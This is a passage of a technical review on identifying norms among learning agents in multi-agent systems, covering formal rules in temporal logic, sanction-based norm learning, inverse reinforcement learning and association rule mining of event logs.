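# Identifying norms among learning agents and expressing them as formal rules

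## What a norm is and what identifying one requires

A multi-agent system is a group of autonomous programs or machines, called agents, that act in a shared environment, such as cars on a road or robots in a warehouse. When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can come to follow rules that no designer wrote down. Norm identification uses evidence, mostly records of behaviour, to find out which rules are in force in such a group. Much of the research also aims to express each rule in a formal language, which has exact syntax and meaning, so that a program can decide whether given behaviour satisfies the rule.

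A norm, in this sense, is a rule that a group of agents shares and that an agent is physically able to break. It marks behaviour as required, forbidden or allowed. For example, a fleet of delivery robots with a single charger might have two norms: no robot unplugs another while it is charging, and a robot with a full battery leaves the charger within five steps if another is waiting. The rule against unplugging is a competitive norm because it limits how rivals may pursue something they cannot all have. The rule about leaving is a cooperative norm because a robot that follows it gives up its place for a joint result, keeping every robot in the fleet working.

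If the charger locked its plug, this physical constraint would make unplugging impossible, and the fleet would need no rule against it. Building a rule into the environment in this way is called regimentation, and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) lists it with sanctioning as the two ways of enforcing a norm. A sanction is a penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a violation, such as the other robots refusing the offender a place in the queue. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) prefer sanctions for open systems, which agents of unknown design can enter and leave, because regimentation restricts those agents more than necessary. They also distinguish goals from norms, which must address something the agent controls, such as whether it drives faster than 100 km/h. Avoiding collisions may be an objective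 of a traffic system, but whether a car collides depends partly on other drivers and the weather.

Habits are harder to tell apart from norms, since both produce regular behaviour. In *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, Sontuoso (2024) follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in tying a social norm to group members' beliefs about what others will do and what others consider right. A robot that recharges every night only because deliveries stop at night has a habit. No other robot's behaviour depends on this routine, and none reacts if it changes. Observers can rarely inspect software agents' beliefs, if the agents have any, so they rely on outward signs such as sanctions.

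A prohibition forbids something, and an obligation requires something, often by a deadline. A permission covers what no prohibition rules out, or makes an exception to a broader prohibition. Sources differ on how fundamental the difference between prohibition and obligation is. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) distinguishes them because one act fulfils an obligation, while refraining once does not fulfil a prohibition. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, hold that negation can turn either into the other. The disagreement mostly disappears if an obligation can require something to stay true throughout a period, not just to happen once.

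### Agents that learn by trial and error

Researchers commonly model a fleet like this one as a Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state s, which here includes every robot's position and battery level, and which robot holds the charger. Each agent i chooses an action a_i, and the current state and all the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state s′. Each agent then receives its own reward R_i(s, a_i, s′), for example one point per parcel delivered. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1.

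Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to this model as functions that take one agent's history of states and actions and return 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. These functions do not change the transition probabilities, so agents can still break the norms.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents do not know in advance how best to play. They all learn at the same time, each trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to high reward. Sontuoso contrasts this with classical game theory, which looks for the strategies of agents who are already experienced. Learning changes an agent's policy, a mapping from situations to actions. The policy is often a neural network, so training produces a large collection of numbers. A robot may reliably leave a charging rival alone, but an engineer who inspected its software would not find that rule written there.

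### The charger norms as formulas

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional norms. A conditional norm has a triggering condition, a state that it forbids (P) or requires (O), and a deadline. A trace is a recorded sequence of states. It violates a prohibition if the condition holds at some step and the forbidden state occurs at that step or later, before the deadline. It violates an obligation if the condition holds and the deadline arrives without the required state having occurred.

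Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, is a language for statements about one sequence of events. Its formulas combine simple facts that are true or false at each step. For a robot A, five facts are enough:

- *charging*: A is plugged in and its battery is not yet full
- *full*: A is plugged in and its battery is full
- *unplug*: another robot pulls A's plug during this step
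- *waiting*: another robot is waiting for the charger
- *away*: A is no longer at the charger

| | Competitive norm | Cooperative norm |
|---|---|---|
| In words | While A is charging, no other robot may unplug it. | If A is full and another robot is waiting, A must leave within five steps. |
| Condition | charging | full ∧ waiting |
| Forbidden or required | P(unplug) | O(away) |
| Deadline | full | five steps after the condition holds |
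| LTL | G (charging → (¬unplug W full)) | G ((full ∧ waiting) → F≤5 away) |

G means "at every step", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". W, the weak until, means that its left side stays true until its right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The competitive norm therefore means that, at every step, if A is charging, no robot unplugs A until A is full. The ordinary until, U, would also require the battery to fill up eventually, which the other robots cannot guarantee. Since *charging* is true only while the battery is not full, the shorter formula G (charging → ¬unplug) is violated in the same cases.

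F means "eventually" and sets no deadline, so the norm uses F≤5 away, which is shorthand for X away ∨ XX away ∨ XXX away ∨ XXXX away ∨ XXXXX away, where X means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or". Suppose A is full and another robot is waiting at step 10. A complies if it is away at any step from 11 to 15. If it stays through step 15, it has violated the norm. If the recording stops at step 12, before the deadline, there is no violation under the definition of Dell'Anna and colleagues.

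Writing the rule as a formula requires decisions that the English sentence leaves open. Under this formula, for example, A must still leave even if the waiting robot stops waiting at step 12. A designer who would rather release A from this obligation can replace *away* with (away ∨ ¬waiting). The definitions in the literature involve similar choices. If a rival pulls A's plug in the same step that the battery becomes full, this counts as a violation under the 2021 definition of a violated prohibition but not under the 2022 definition, which the formula in the table follows.

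Conditional norms are awkward for counting steps because their deadline is a property of a single state. For example, Dell'Anna and colleagues note that no conditional norm can allow the trace (s1, s2, s3) while forbidding (s1, s1, s2, s3), in which s1 lasts one step longer. A deadline of five steps fits their format only if the states include a counter. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) instead defines the deadline as a number of steps after the triggering action ends, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attach a duration to each obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also write norms in a first-order language, whose rules can refer to any robot, whereas LTL needs a separate copy of each formula for every robot in the fleet.

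### Identifying, designing, explaining and checking

Identifying norms means finding the rules a group already follows, whereas designing norms means choosing rules that would serve some objective, whether or not anyone follows them yet. As Dell'Anna and colleagues recount, Shoham and Tennenholtz studied in 1995 how to compute "social laws" that guarantee agents can always get from one important state to another. Later work restated the problem in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for describing what a group can bring about whatever the others do. These methods assume a complete model of the agents' behaviour.

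Designing a norm from data is easy to confuse with identifying one. In the approach of Dell'Anna and colleagues, someone labels each trace as good or bad for the system's objective, and an algorithm searches for a norm that all the bad traces violate and none of the good ones do. Given enough recordings of flat batteries, the algorithm might propose that robots charge only to 80 per cent. That rule could serve the objective very well even if no robot had ever followed it.

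Explaining why norms arise, spread and settle is a separate task from identifying them. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work for artificial agents. A good theory of emergence would not replace observation. Sontuoso describes a model with several stable outcomes, in which agents prefer to act like those around them and choose among a few distinct options, as with a dress code. Two fleets with identical robots and rewards could therefore end up with different charging rules, and an observer would have to watch each fleet to learn which rule it follows.

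Compliance checking tests whether a trace, or every possible run of a system, satisfies a rule that is already written, whereas identification has to produce the rule first. Checking a finite trace against a conditional norm takes time proportional to the length of the trace, according to Dell'Anna and colleagues, which makes monitoring a running system practical.

### Why the open problem is hard

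The unsolved problem is to identify norms among several agents that learn at the same time and have partly conflicting interests, and to express each norm as a formal rule that a person can understand.

Norms are inferred from agents' behaviour, which changes as the agents learn. A fully charged robot might stay at the charger for twelve steps early in training and for three later, so an average over the whole record would describe a rule that never held. The agents also respond to one another, so a change in one agent's policy changes the others' policies. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make inference manageable by having each agent assume that all the others already know the norms with certainty. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, because the others may be just as unsure. In their framework, a set of norms is stable only when the agents' beliefs have converged on it, and before then there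 may be no shared norm to identify.

Conflicting interests create a different difficulty, because self-interest alone can lead a robot to show restraint. Suppose that unplugging a rival gains a robot g units of reward now but provokes retaliation that loses it c units k steps later. Restraint then yields more reward whenever the discounted loss, γ^k·c, is greater than g. A fleet of such robots would produce traces with no unplugging, just as a fleet that obeys a prohibition would. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan infer norms from apparent violations of self-interest, which works only to the extent that the observer includes the long-run losses from retaliation in self-interest. Robots that cannot retaliate, for example because they are about to leave the fleet, would provide better evidence. If the others still leave them plugged in, fear of retaliation by the victim is a poor explanation. Bayesian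 methods can weigh the two explanations, provided that strategic restraint is among the hypotheses.

When agents' interests partly conflict, more than one rule can also be reasonable. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) treats bargaining problems as settings with several efficient but incompatible norms. For example, one group of robots may give the charger to whichever robot arrived first, and another to whichever has the emptiest battery. A method that assumes a single norm for the whole population would either report one of these norms and classify the other group as violators, or find no norm.

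Before the search for a formal rule can start, someone has to choose a vocabulary of facts to record. If it leaves out *waiting*, the search cannot find a rule that depends on whether an agent is waiting. The search is also computationally hard. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether even a single conditional norm separates the good traces from the bad is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their result applies to traces already labelled good or bad, and an observer of a learning population usually has no such labels.

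Writing a rule formally does not ensure that people understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time windows. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied a given rule would win a game of capture the flag. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half the rules in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have had an expected score of 50 per cent. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. Their task is harder than reading one rule about a charger, because it requires reasoning about all the plans the rule allows, but anyone who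 approves a norm for use has to do something similar. Training only partly solves the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about LTL among people trained in formal methods, and warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood property without any safeguard.

Plainer descriptions of learned behaviour can help people understand it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about which robots could do a task, and in what order tasks had to happen, more accurately with a new kind of summary than with a baseline. Such a summary describes who does what and when, but does not mark any of it as required or forbidden.

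### The 2020 agenda and the 2026 review

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme for agents that find ways to improve their joint welfare. It includes norms as decentralised institutions, which work without a central authority, and distinguishes them from conventions. A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, coordinates agents who have the same interest. A norm applies in situations of mixed motives, where social rewards and sanctions reinforce the pattern. Both charger rules are norms on this account.

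The agenda also reports that norms are commonly understood as equilibria, patterns from which no agent gains by departing alone. It calls tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, a self-reinforcing norm. If norms are equilibria, there is little difference between obeying a norm and avoiding retaliation. This may be harmless when describing past traces, but it matters for prediction, since robots that hold back only because their rivals can retaliate will unplug a newcomer that cannot. Dafoe and colleagues' list of open work includes algorithms that predict which norms will have the best properties, a better understanding of how mixed groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms, and agents that carry norms over to new circumstances and partners.

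Progress on identification has been limited since then. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) searched for work published from 2009 to 2024 and found 35 studies that met their criteria. Six had no experiments, 13 used toy examples, and 16 used richer settings. Only one or two papers a year appeared after 2018. The review left out preprints and papers not about normative systems, so it would miss research that learns temporal formulas from behaviour without calling them norms.

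Most of the agent-based methods in the review learn norms by watching other agents. An agent can also act and see what gets sanctioned, which means breaking norms to learn them, or ask, which requires a shared way of communicating about norms. Watching is safe, but it makes prohibitions hard to identify. If every robot obeys a norm against pulling plugs, an observer can't tell whether unplugging is forbidden or just never useful. Many methods treat rare behaviour as probably forbidden, but Alcaraz and colleagues object that when there are many possible actions, most are rare because they are irrelevant.

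Alcaraz and colleagues found similar weaknesses in separating one agent's personal rule from a group's norm. Counting repetitions fails if the observer sees few agents or the population contains sub-communities, and detecting those sub-communities was the least studied question. Norms that drift over time had received more attention, through methods that update their conclusions as new evidence arrives. Few of these methods accounted for many agents with similar learning methods joining the same population. Such agents can converge on each other's early behaviour and stop exploring, which slows the discovery of any new norm. Alcaraz and colleagues ask first for shared test environments in which norms can emerge, be broken and change, with common measures of accuracy, and then for methods that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

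## Agents that learn norms from public sanctions without writing them down

Sanctions are visible evidence of a norm. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from this evidence. Each agent sees who punished whom across the whole group, trains a neural network to predict what the group punishes, and earns a small extra reward for punishing in line with the prediction. Groups of these agents settled on shared ways of working and punished departures from them, but no agent ever states the norm.

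### How the classifier learns and changes the rewards

The agents play a Markov game with a public record of sanctions added. An agent sanctions another by hitting it with a short-range "zapping" beam, so agent i has a sanctioning opportunity whenever agent j is in range. If i zaps j, this is recorded as disapproval (z = 1), and any other action is recorded as approval (z = 0). Each entry also includes the context c, which in these experiments is the single image i saw just before acting. Every agent receives every entry, but no agent sees another's rewards or policy. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to a database of every time one driver could have honked at another, and whether the driver did.

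Each agent has its own classifier Ψ, a neural network that takes the image c and outputs the probability that the group would punish. Over M recorded opportunities, training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

If the classifier outputs 0.8 for a scene, that scene adds about 0.22 to the sum when a zap followed and about 1.61 when none did, so confident mistakes add the most to the sum.

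Each update uses 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments and gives the two groups equal weight by averaging them separately. A well-fitted classifier therefore outputs more than 0.5 wherever zaps are more frequent than average, even if they are rare. Suppose agents zap at 3 per cent of all opportunities but at 6 per cent of those with a grey target. The classifier would output about 0.67 for grey targets, although agents do not zap at 94 per cent of those opportunities.

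The prediction then changes the agent's reward. An agent that zaps receives a bonus α if its classifier's output is at least 0.5 and a penalty β if the output is lower. An agent that doesn't zap receives neither. Vinitsky and colleagues set β to twice α. The policy network also receives the yes-or-no prediction as an input.

Agents learn to comply to avoid being zapped, since compliance itself earns no direct reward. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap before the mark fades removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. As more agents punish the same behaviour, the record becomes more consistent, the classifiers become more accurate, and agents lose more by engaging in that behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, because it can turn a weak, accidental pattern in early punishments into a norm.

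### Berries, pollution and the comparison agents

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat and replant berries of three colours. A berry site produces faster when its colour covers more of the map, and it produces three times as fast on a map of one colour as on an evenly divided map. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. All the agents therefore gain from settling on one colour, but the two halves prefer different colours. Each agent would also rather eat than plant. In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow faster when one of two types of pollution outweighs the other, so the agents need to clean the same type.

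The comparison agents used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, but without the bonus and penalty. Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups of each kind in the berry game and 10 in the pollution game. With the classifier, the most common colour covered more than half the berry sites on average. Total reward was higher in both games, though they report it only as curves. This total includes the reward agents lost when punished and leaves out the artificial bonus. The number of zaps did not visibly change in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain came from a change in whom the agents zapped, not from less zapping.

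Some groups of agents settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers, because early planting and punishment happened to favour that colour.

To test whether these patterns were norms or just habits, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely agents of each colour were to be zapped. Agents take the colour of the berry they last planted and usually turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is often a free-rider. They compared grey agents, and agents of the second most common colour, with agents of the dominant colour. With the classifier, agents that deviated from the dominant colour were punished more. This is stronger evidence of a norm than uniform planting, which could also result from imitation or chance.

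Further tests in the pollution game showed that the method depends on when the classifier stops training. The main experiments stop it after 50 to 100 million steps. When training continued, total reward rose sharply at first and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish why, but one of their explanations is that once punishment has ended free-riding, the record contains no examples of free-riding being punished, so the network loses what it had learned about it and free-riding returns. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but the agent then cannot update its model of the norm if the group's norm later changes. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than the comparison agents but worse than agents with the public record.

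### Silly rules

In the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, the group itself generates the norm. An earlier paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, January 2022), fixed the norm in advance and studied only how agents learn to follow and enforce it. It borrowed the term "silly rule" from earlier work, where it means a rule with no direct effect on welfare, such as many dress codes. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had argued formally that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules impose no losses. Köster and colleagues asked whether such a rule could help even when enforcing it causes large losses.

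Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which berry had caused the loss.

The experiment had three conditions. With no rules, an agent that zapped another lost 20 points and its target lost 35. With the important rule, an agent that ate a pink berry appeared in a different colour to the others, and zapping it earned the punisher 15 points while the target still lost 35. The silly rule condition kept this taboo and added an identical one on a harmless teal berry. Even a correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, so the extra taboo seemed to do nothing but reduce the score.

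Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Under both sets of rules they did, and their total reward was then higher than without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Groups with the silly rule as well as the important one did best for a substantial part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. Groups with the silly rule did significantly better than those with only the important rule in the fourth and fifth periods, after correction for multiple comparisons (uncorrected p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003).

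The order in which the agents learned suggests why. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then became better at zapping marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. A second taboo led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. That skill carries over from one rule to another, because chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, while agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately.

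Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). In populations with the silly rule, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). Köster and colleagues also stopped the agents' learning and tested each one alone in an empty room with one object for up to 30 steps. In these tests, agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished a marked player more than agents trained with the important rule alone.

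An observer who identified norms by their usefulness to the group would find the pink taboo and dismiss the teal one, although the agents enforced both in the same way. The enforcers did not need to know either rule, because the simulation marked violators for them. An agent that had learned only to zap anyone marked could enforce any list of forbidden berries without representing which berries were on it.

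### A norm in network weights

Vinitsky and colleagues removed the fixed marking scheme and made each agent learn what the group punishes. Their classifier predicts zaps accurately, but its accuracy doesn't show which rule it has learned, and someone would need to know that to write the norm down. They suggest two simple possibilities. Agents may zap others who could compete with them for a visible berry, or they may zap others of a particular colour. The first would be a competitive norm. If the colour is grey, the second would be a cooperative norm about doing one's share of the planting.

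The image also omits part of the rule. In the pollution game, an agent turns grey when it eats a 21st apple without having cleaned since the first. A person could write this norm as "clean at least once in every 20 apples". The simulation counts the apples and displays the result as a colour, so the classifier does not count them. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs a visible cue of this kind, and suggest using short video clips to learn other norms.

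Cues can also fail to match the behaviour they stand for. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents on a nearly uniform map had few berries left to replant and risked being mistaken for free-riders. They rapidly recoloured berries to avoid turning grey, so Vinitsky and colleagues changed the colour rule. If the norm had been written down, a designer could have asked beforehand whether it required useful planting or only the right colour.

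Suppose cars learned from honking in the same way, and impatient drivers often honked at cars that stopped for pedestrians. The classifier might learn that stopping is disapproved of, which would conflict with traffic law. An engineer could discover this by testing the classifier on many scenes, but could not compare its weights with the wording of the law. Combining norms is difficult for the same reason. A program can search two formulas for a situation in which obeying one means breaking the other, but with two classifiers trained on honking in different cities, an engineer can only compare their predictions on scenes someone thinks to test.

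Related research often leaves norms implicit. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed attempts to make reinforcement learning agents behave ethically. Most of the work changed the reward function or the policy, and most papers did not explicitly state which ethical specification they used.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. A large negative reward for eating teal berries would resemble a prohibition, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even with a single agent, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Having several agents adds further ambiguity.

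*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Suppose that hunting stag together earns each player 3 points, hunting hare together earns each 1, and choosing differently earns nothing. A player should then hunt stag only if the other is likely enough to do the same. An observer who sees only joint stag hunts learns only that neither player would gain by switching alone. The same behaviour fits payoffs of 2 for a joint stag hunt, 0 for different choices and −1 for a joint hare hunt, which make stag the better choice whatever the other player does. If a newcomer always hunted hare, a player with the first payoffs would switch to hare, while a player with the second would keep hunting stag.

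Researchers often narrow the possibilities by assuming a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always, and each responds to the others' actual choice probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this assumption rules out misleading payoffs like the second set above, but still does not determine the rewards. Each agent's reward depends on the actions of all the agents, but its policy describes only its own actions. If two agents have five actions each, every state has 25 joint actions and therefore 25 unknown rewards per agent, but each agent's policy supplies only four independent probabilities. Stronger assumptions can determine the rewards more fully. For example, in a zero-sum game where the reward is the sum of one term for each player's action, the rewards are unique up to an added constant.

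More recent work gives more precise conditions for uniqueness. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers the rewards in competitive games and a measure of the players' rationality. It proves that the solution is unique exactly when a matrix built from the players' policies has full column rank and the players do not choose all actions equally often. The proof assumes known transition probabilities and a quantal response equilibrium. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives related rank conditions and, when they fail, recovers the whole set of rewards that could explain the observed equilibrium.

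Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop the equilibrium assumption in *MA-UITD* and infer rewards from a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator or a model of the environment. They represent each agent's reward as a weighted sum of features of the state it reaches, and estimate the long-run value of its actions by averaging over what that agent expects the others to do. They choose features and weights that make the recorded actions score higher than sampled alternatives. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated games with discrete actions, and found different rewards for leaders and followers in recordings of foraging animals. Zhang and colleagues aim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true ones.

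Their method still assumes that the recordings come from a joint policy that does not change, and that each agent's expectations match how the others behave. Both assumptions are doubtful for a learning population, and neither would hold early in the berry game.

Perfectly recovered rewards would not list the norms either. An agent in the berry game that avoids turning grey is rewarded for eating berries and for not being zapped, but not for its colour. The norm would appear in the other agents' rewards as a bonus for zapping in certain scenes, and someone would still have to work out what those scenes have in common.

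### Starting from the formula

Temporal logic can express a rule in readable form, which rewards cannot, but most work that combines it with reinforcement learning starts with a rule that is already written. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) present Almanac as the first method for training several agents to satisfy formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). Earlier methods that handled full LTL or guaranteed correct results were limited to one agent and one formula.

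A designer gives Almanac a set of formulas φ_j, each with a weight w_j. Almanac searches for the joint policy π that maximises Σ w_j Pr(φ_j), where Pr(φ_j) is the probability that the agents' behaviour under π satisfies φ_j. To do this, it converts each formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress by changing state as events occur. For the charger norm with the five-step deadline, the automaton would count the steps since the obligation arose. The agents learn to act on the combined state of the environment and the automata, so they can respond to a deadline that the environment does not display. Hammond and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a joint policy that is at least locally optimal.

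Almanac therefore needs to be given the rules that norm identification is meant to find. If the delivery robots developed a queueing rule while learning to satisfy the charger formula, Almanac would not report it. The weights also turn rules into preferences, so agents can trade one rule off against another. With weights of 3 and 1, a policy that always satisfies the first formula and never the second scores 3, while a policy that satisfies each half the time scores 2. This suits a team with a single designer better than it suits rivals who are each entitled to be treated according to the rules.

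Other methods produce rules from behaviour. Some recover temporal formulas from one agent's demonstrations, while Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents infer explicit shared rules using a model of how other agents plan. Neither approach extracts a formula from the weights of a population of agents trained by trial and error.

### Explaining the policies

A summary of learned behaviour, like those tested in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, might describe agents in the berry game as planting red berries and then eating. That description would fit both a group that punishes anyone who plants green and a group that happened to settle on red and punishes nobody. Only the first group has a norm, and the two groups respond differently when an agent plants green.

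To identify norms, an explanation would therefore have to cover how agents respond to violations, including those that have become rare. The single-agent tests of Köster and colleagues suggest a way to find this out. A researcher could show a trained classifier pairs of images that differ only in the colour of the other agent, or only in whether a berry lies between the two agents, and record when the prediction changes. If the prediction changed with the colour but not with the berry, the rule about competing for berries would become less plausible.

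These predictions, or the public record of sanctions, could also replace the human-made labels that Dell'Anna and colleagues' search for formal rules requires. The new labels would be noisy because agents in both of Vinitsky and colleagues' games also zap one another to get at food. If the same recorded behaviour is punished once and ignored once, no conditional norm can separate the two cases, so a method that learns from sanctions has to tolerate some wrong labels.

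## Finding norms in event logs by association rule mining

A record of sanctions can also yield rules that people can read. In *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) designed a software agent that enters a society without knowing its norms, watches which agents punish which, and searches its log for behaviour that could explain the punishments. It searches using association rule mining, which can also find products that customers tend to buy together. The agent produces a short sequence of named events, such as "eat, litter", whereas the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues stores what it learns in network weights.

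### From a log to candidate norms

The agent records each event it observes, with the time, the action and the agents involved. Most events are ordinary, such as eating or moving. In a few, one agent signals approval or disapproval of another. The design allows for rewards as well as sanctions, but the published algorithms use only sanctions, such as yelling or a shake of the head. The agent can recognise a sanction from the start, but does not know what behaviour it punishes.

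When the agent sees a sanction, it extracts the last few events that involved the punisher and the punished agent. The number of events is the window size. With a window of three, an extract from a public park might be "eat, litter, move". The 2010 algorithm then deletes any event that makes up more than a set share of the whole log, on the assumption that an event as common as moving is unlikely to be the offence. This risks deleting a forbidden act that agents commit very often. A later version of the algorithm, in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), omits this step.

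Next, the agent counts how many extracts contain each single event and keeps the events that reach a threshold, for example half of the extracts. It combines these into pairs, counts again, and continues until the sequences reach the window size. Starting with single events saves work, because a sequence cannot occur in more extracts than any event in it. With 24 types of event, the largest number in the 2013 tests, there are 13,824 possible sequences of three, and most never need counting. The procedure adapts the WINEPI algorithm so that an event can repeat within a sequence, since a society might tolerate littering once but not twice.

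Each sequence that reaches the threshold is a candidate norm. The agent asks a neighbour about the candidates one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and stores those that the neighbour confirms. It repeats the process at intervals and deletes a norm when it no longer finds sanctions to support it.

### Support and confidence

Association rule mining commonly judges a rule of the form "if X, then Y" by two numbers. Support is the share of all episodes that contain both X and Y. Confidence is the share of the episodes containing X that also contain Y. Here X is a pattern of behaviour and Y is a sanction. Suppose an observer logs ten visits to the delivery robots' charger:

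| What the robot did, in order | Visits with a sanction | Visits without |
|---|---|---|
| arrive, unplug a rival, charge | 3 | 1 |
| arrive, wait, unplug a rival, charge | 1 | 0 |
| arrive, wait, charge | 0 | 4 |
| arrive, charge | 0 | 1 |

Unplugging and a sanction occur together in four of the ten visits, so the rule "if unplug, then sanction" has a support of 40 per cent. Robots unplugged a rival in five visits, so its confidence is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The other patterns give the following results:

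| Pattern | Support | Confidence | Share of sanctioned visits containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrive | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/4 |
| wait | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| unplug | 4/10 | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| unplug, charge | 4/10 | 4/5 | 4/4 |

The prohibition algorithm uses only the last column, which Savarimuthu and colleagues call the occurrence probability. It is the confidence of the reverse rule, "if sanction, then X". (Their formula divides by the number of events, but their worked example counts episodes.) Arriving scores 100 per cent, the same as unplugging, because every robot has to arrive before it can do anything else. The two differ in the confidence of the forward rule, "if X, then sanction". Robots that arrive receive a sanction 40 per cent of the time, which is the overall rate, while robots that unplug a rival receive one twice as often. The algorithm cannot make this comparison because it discards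 the visits without sanctions.

Even confidence cannot distinguish "unplug" from "unplug, charge", because every robot in this log that unplugs a rival then charges. To tell them apart, the observer would have to ask, or wait for a robot that unplugs a rival and leaves without charging.

The worked example in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* has the same difficulty. Its ten extracts from the park all end in a sanction. Eating and littering each occur in all ten, and moving occurs in four. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the candidates are "eat", "litter", "eat, litter" and "litter, eat". The agent first asks whether eating is forbidden, and asks about littering only after a neighbour says no.

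### Litter in a simulated park

The main test took place in a simulated park with 100 agents. Of these, 46 littered and 50 did not. The remaining four did not litter either, and punished some of the littering they saw.

In the 2010 run, one agent found seven candidates with a threshold of 25 per cent and three with a threshold of 50 per cent. At 100 per cent it found only "eat" and missed the real norm. Littering appeared in only half of its extracts, probably because the litter had often fallen before the window began. In the 2013 run, littering appeared in every extract, and the 100 per cent threshold left "eat", "litter" and "eat, litter". The counts alone were not enough to identify littering as the norm in either run.

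The agents therefore depended on their neighbours' answers. All of them had identified the norm by iteration 91 when they could ask only the four punishers, and in just seven iterations when they could ask any agent that already held the norm. The second method was faster because agents passed on answers, and a wrong answer would presumably spread just as fast.

This also makes it hard to separate identifying a norm from creating one. The punishers act on what Savarimuthu and colleagues call personal norms, which other agents need not share. At the start of the run, only four agents in 100 enforce anything, so there is arguably no group norm to find. Each agent that infers the norm and confirms it to others helps turn the punishers' preference into a shared rule.

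Further runs tested whether agents could keep up with changing norms. Fifty agents moved among four societies, and so did the punishers. Two punishers punished littering and two punished eating. In one society the last punisher left at about iteration 463, and both norms had disappeared by iteration 560. Agents that remembered the norms of societies they had left did better when they returned, because they could immediately ask whether the old norm still applied. On average, 77 per cent of agents held the norm with this memory, compared with 47 per cent without it.

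### Tips in a simulated restaurant

Obligations need a separate algorithm because an agent violates them by not doing something. A customer who fails to tip produces the log "order, eat, pay, depart", followed by a sanction from the waiter. Mining the sanctioned episodes would find "pay, depart" in all of them, although neither action is the offence.

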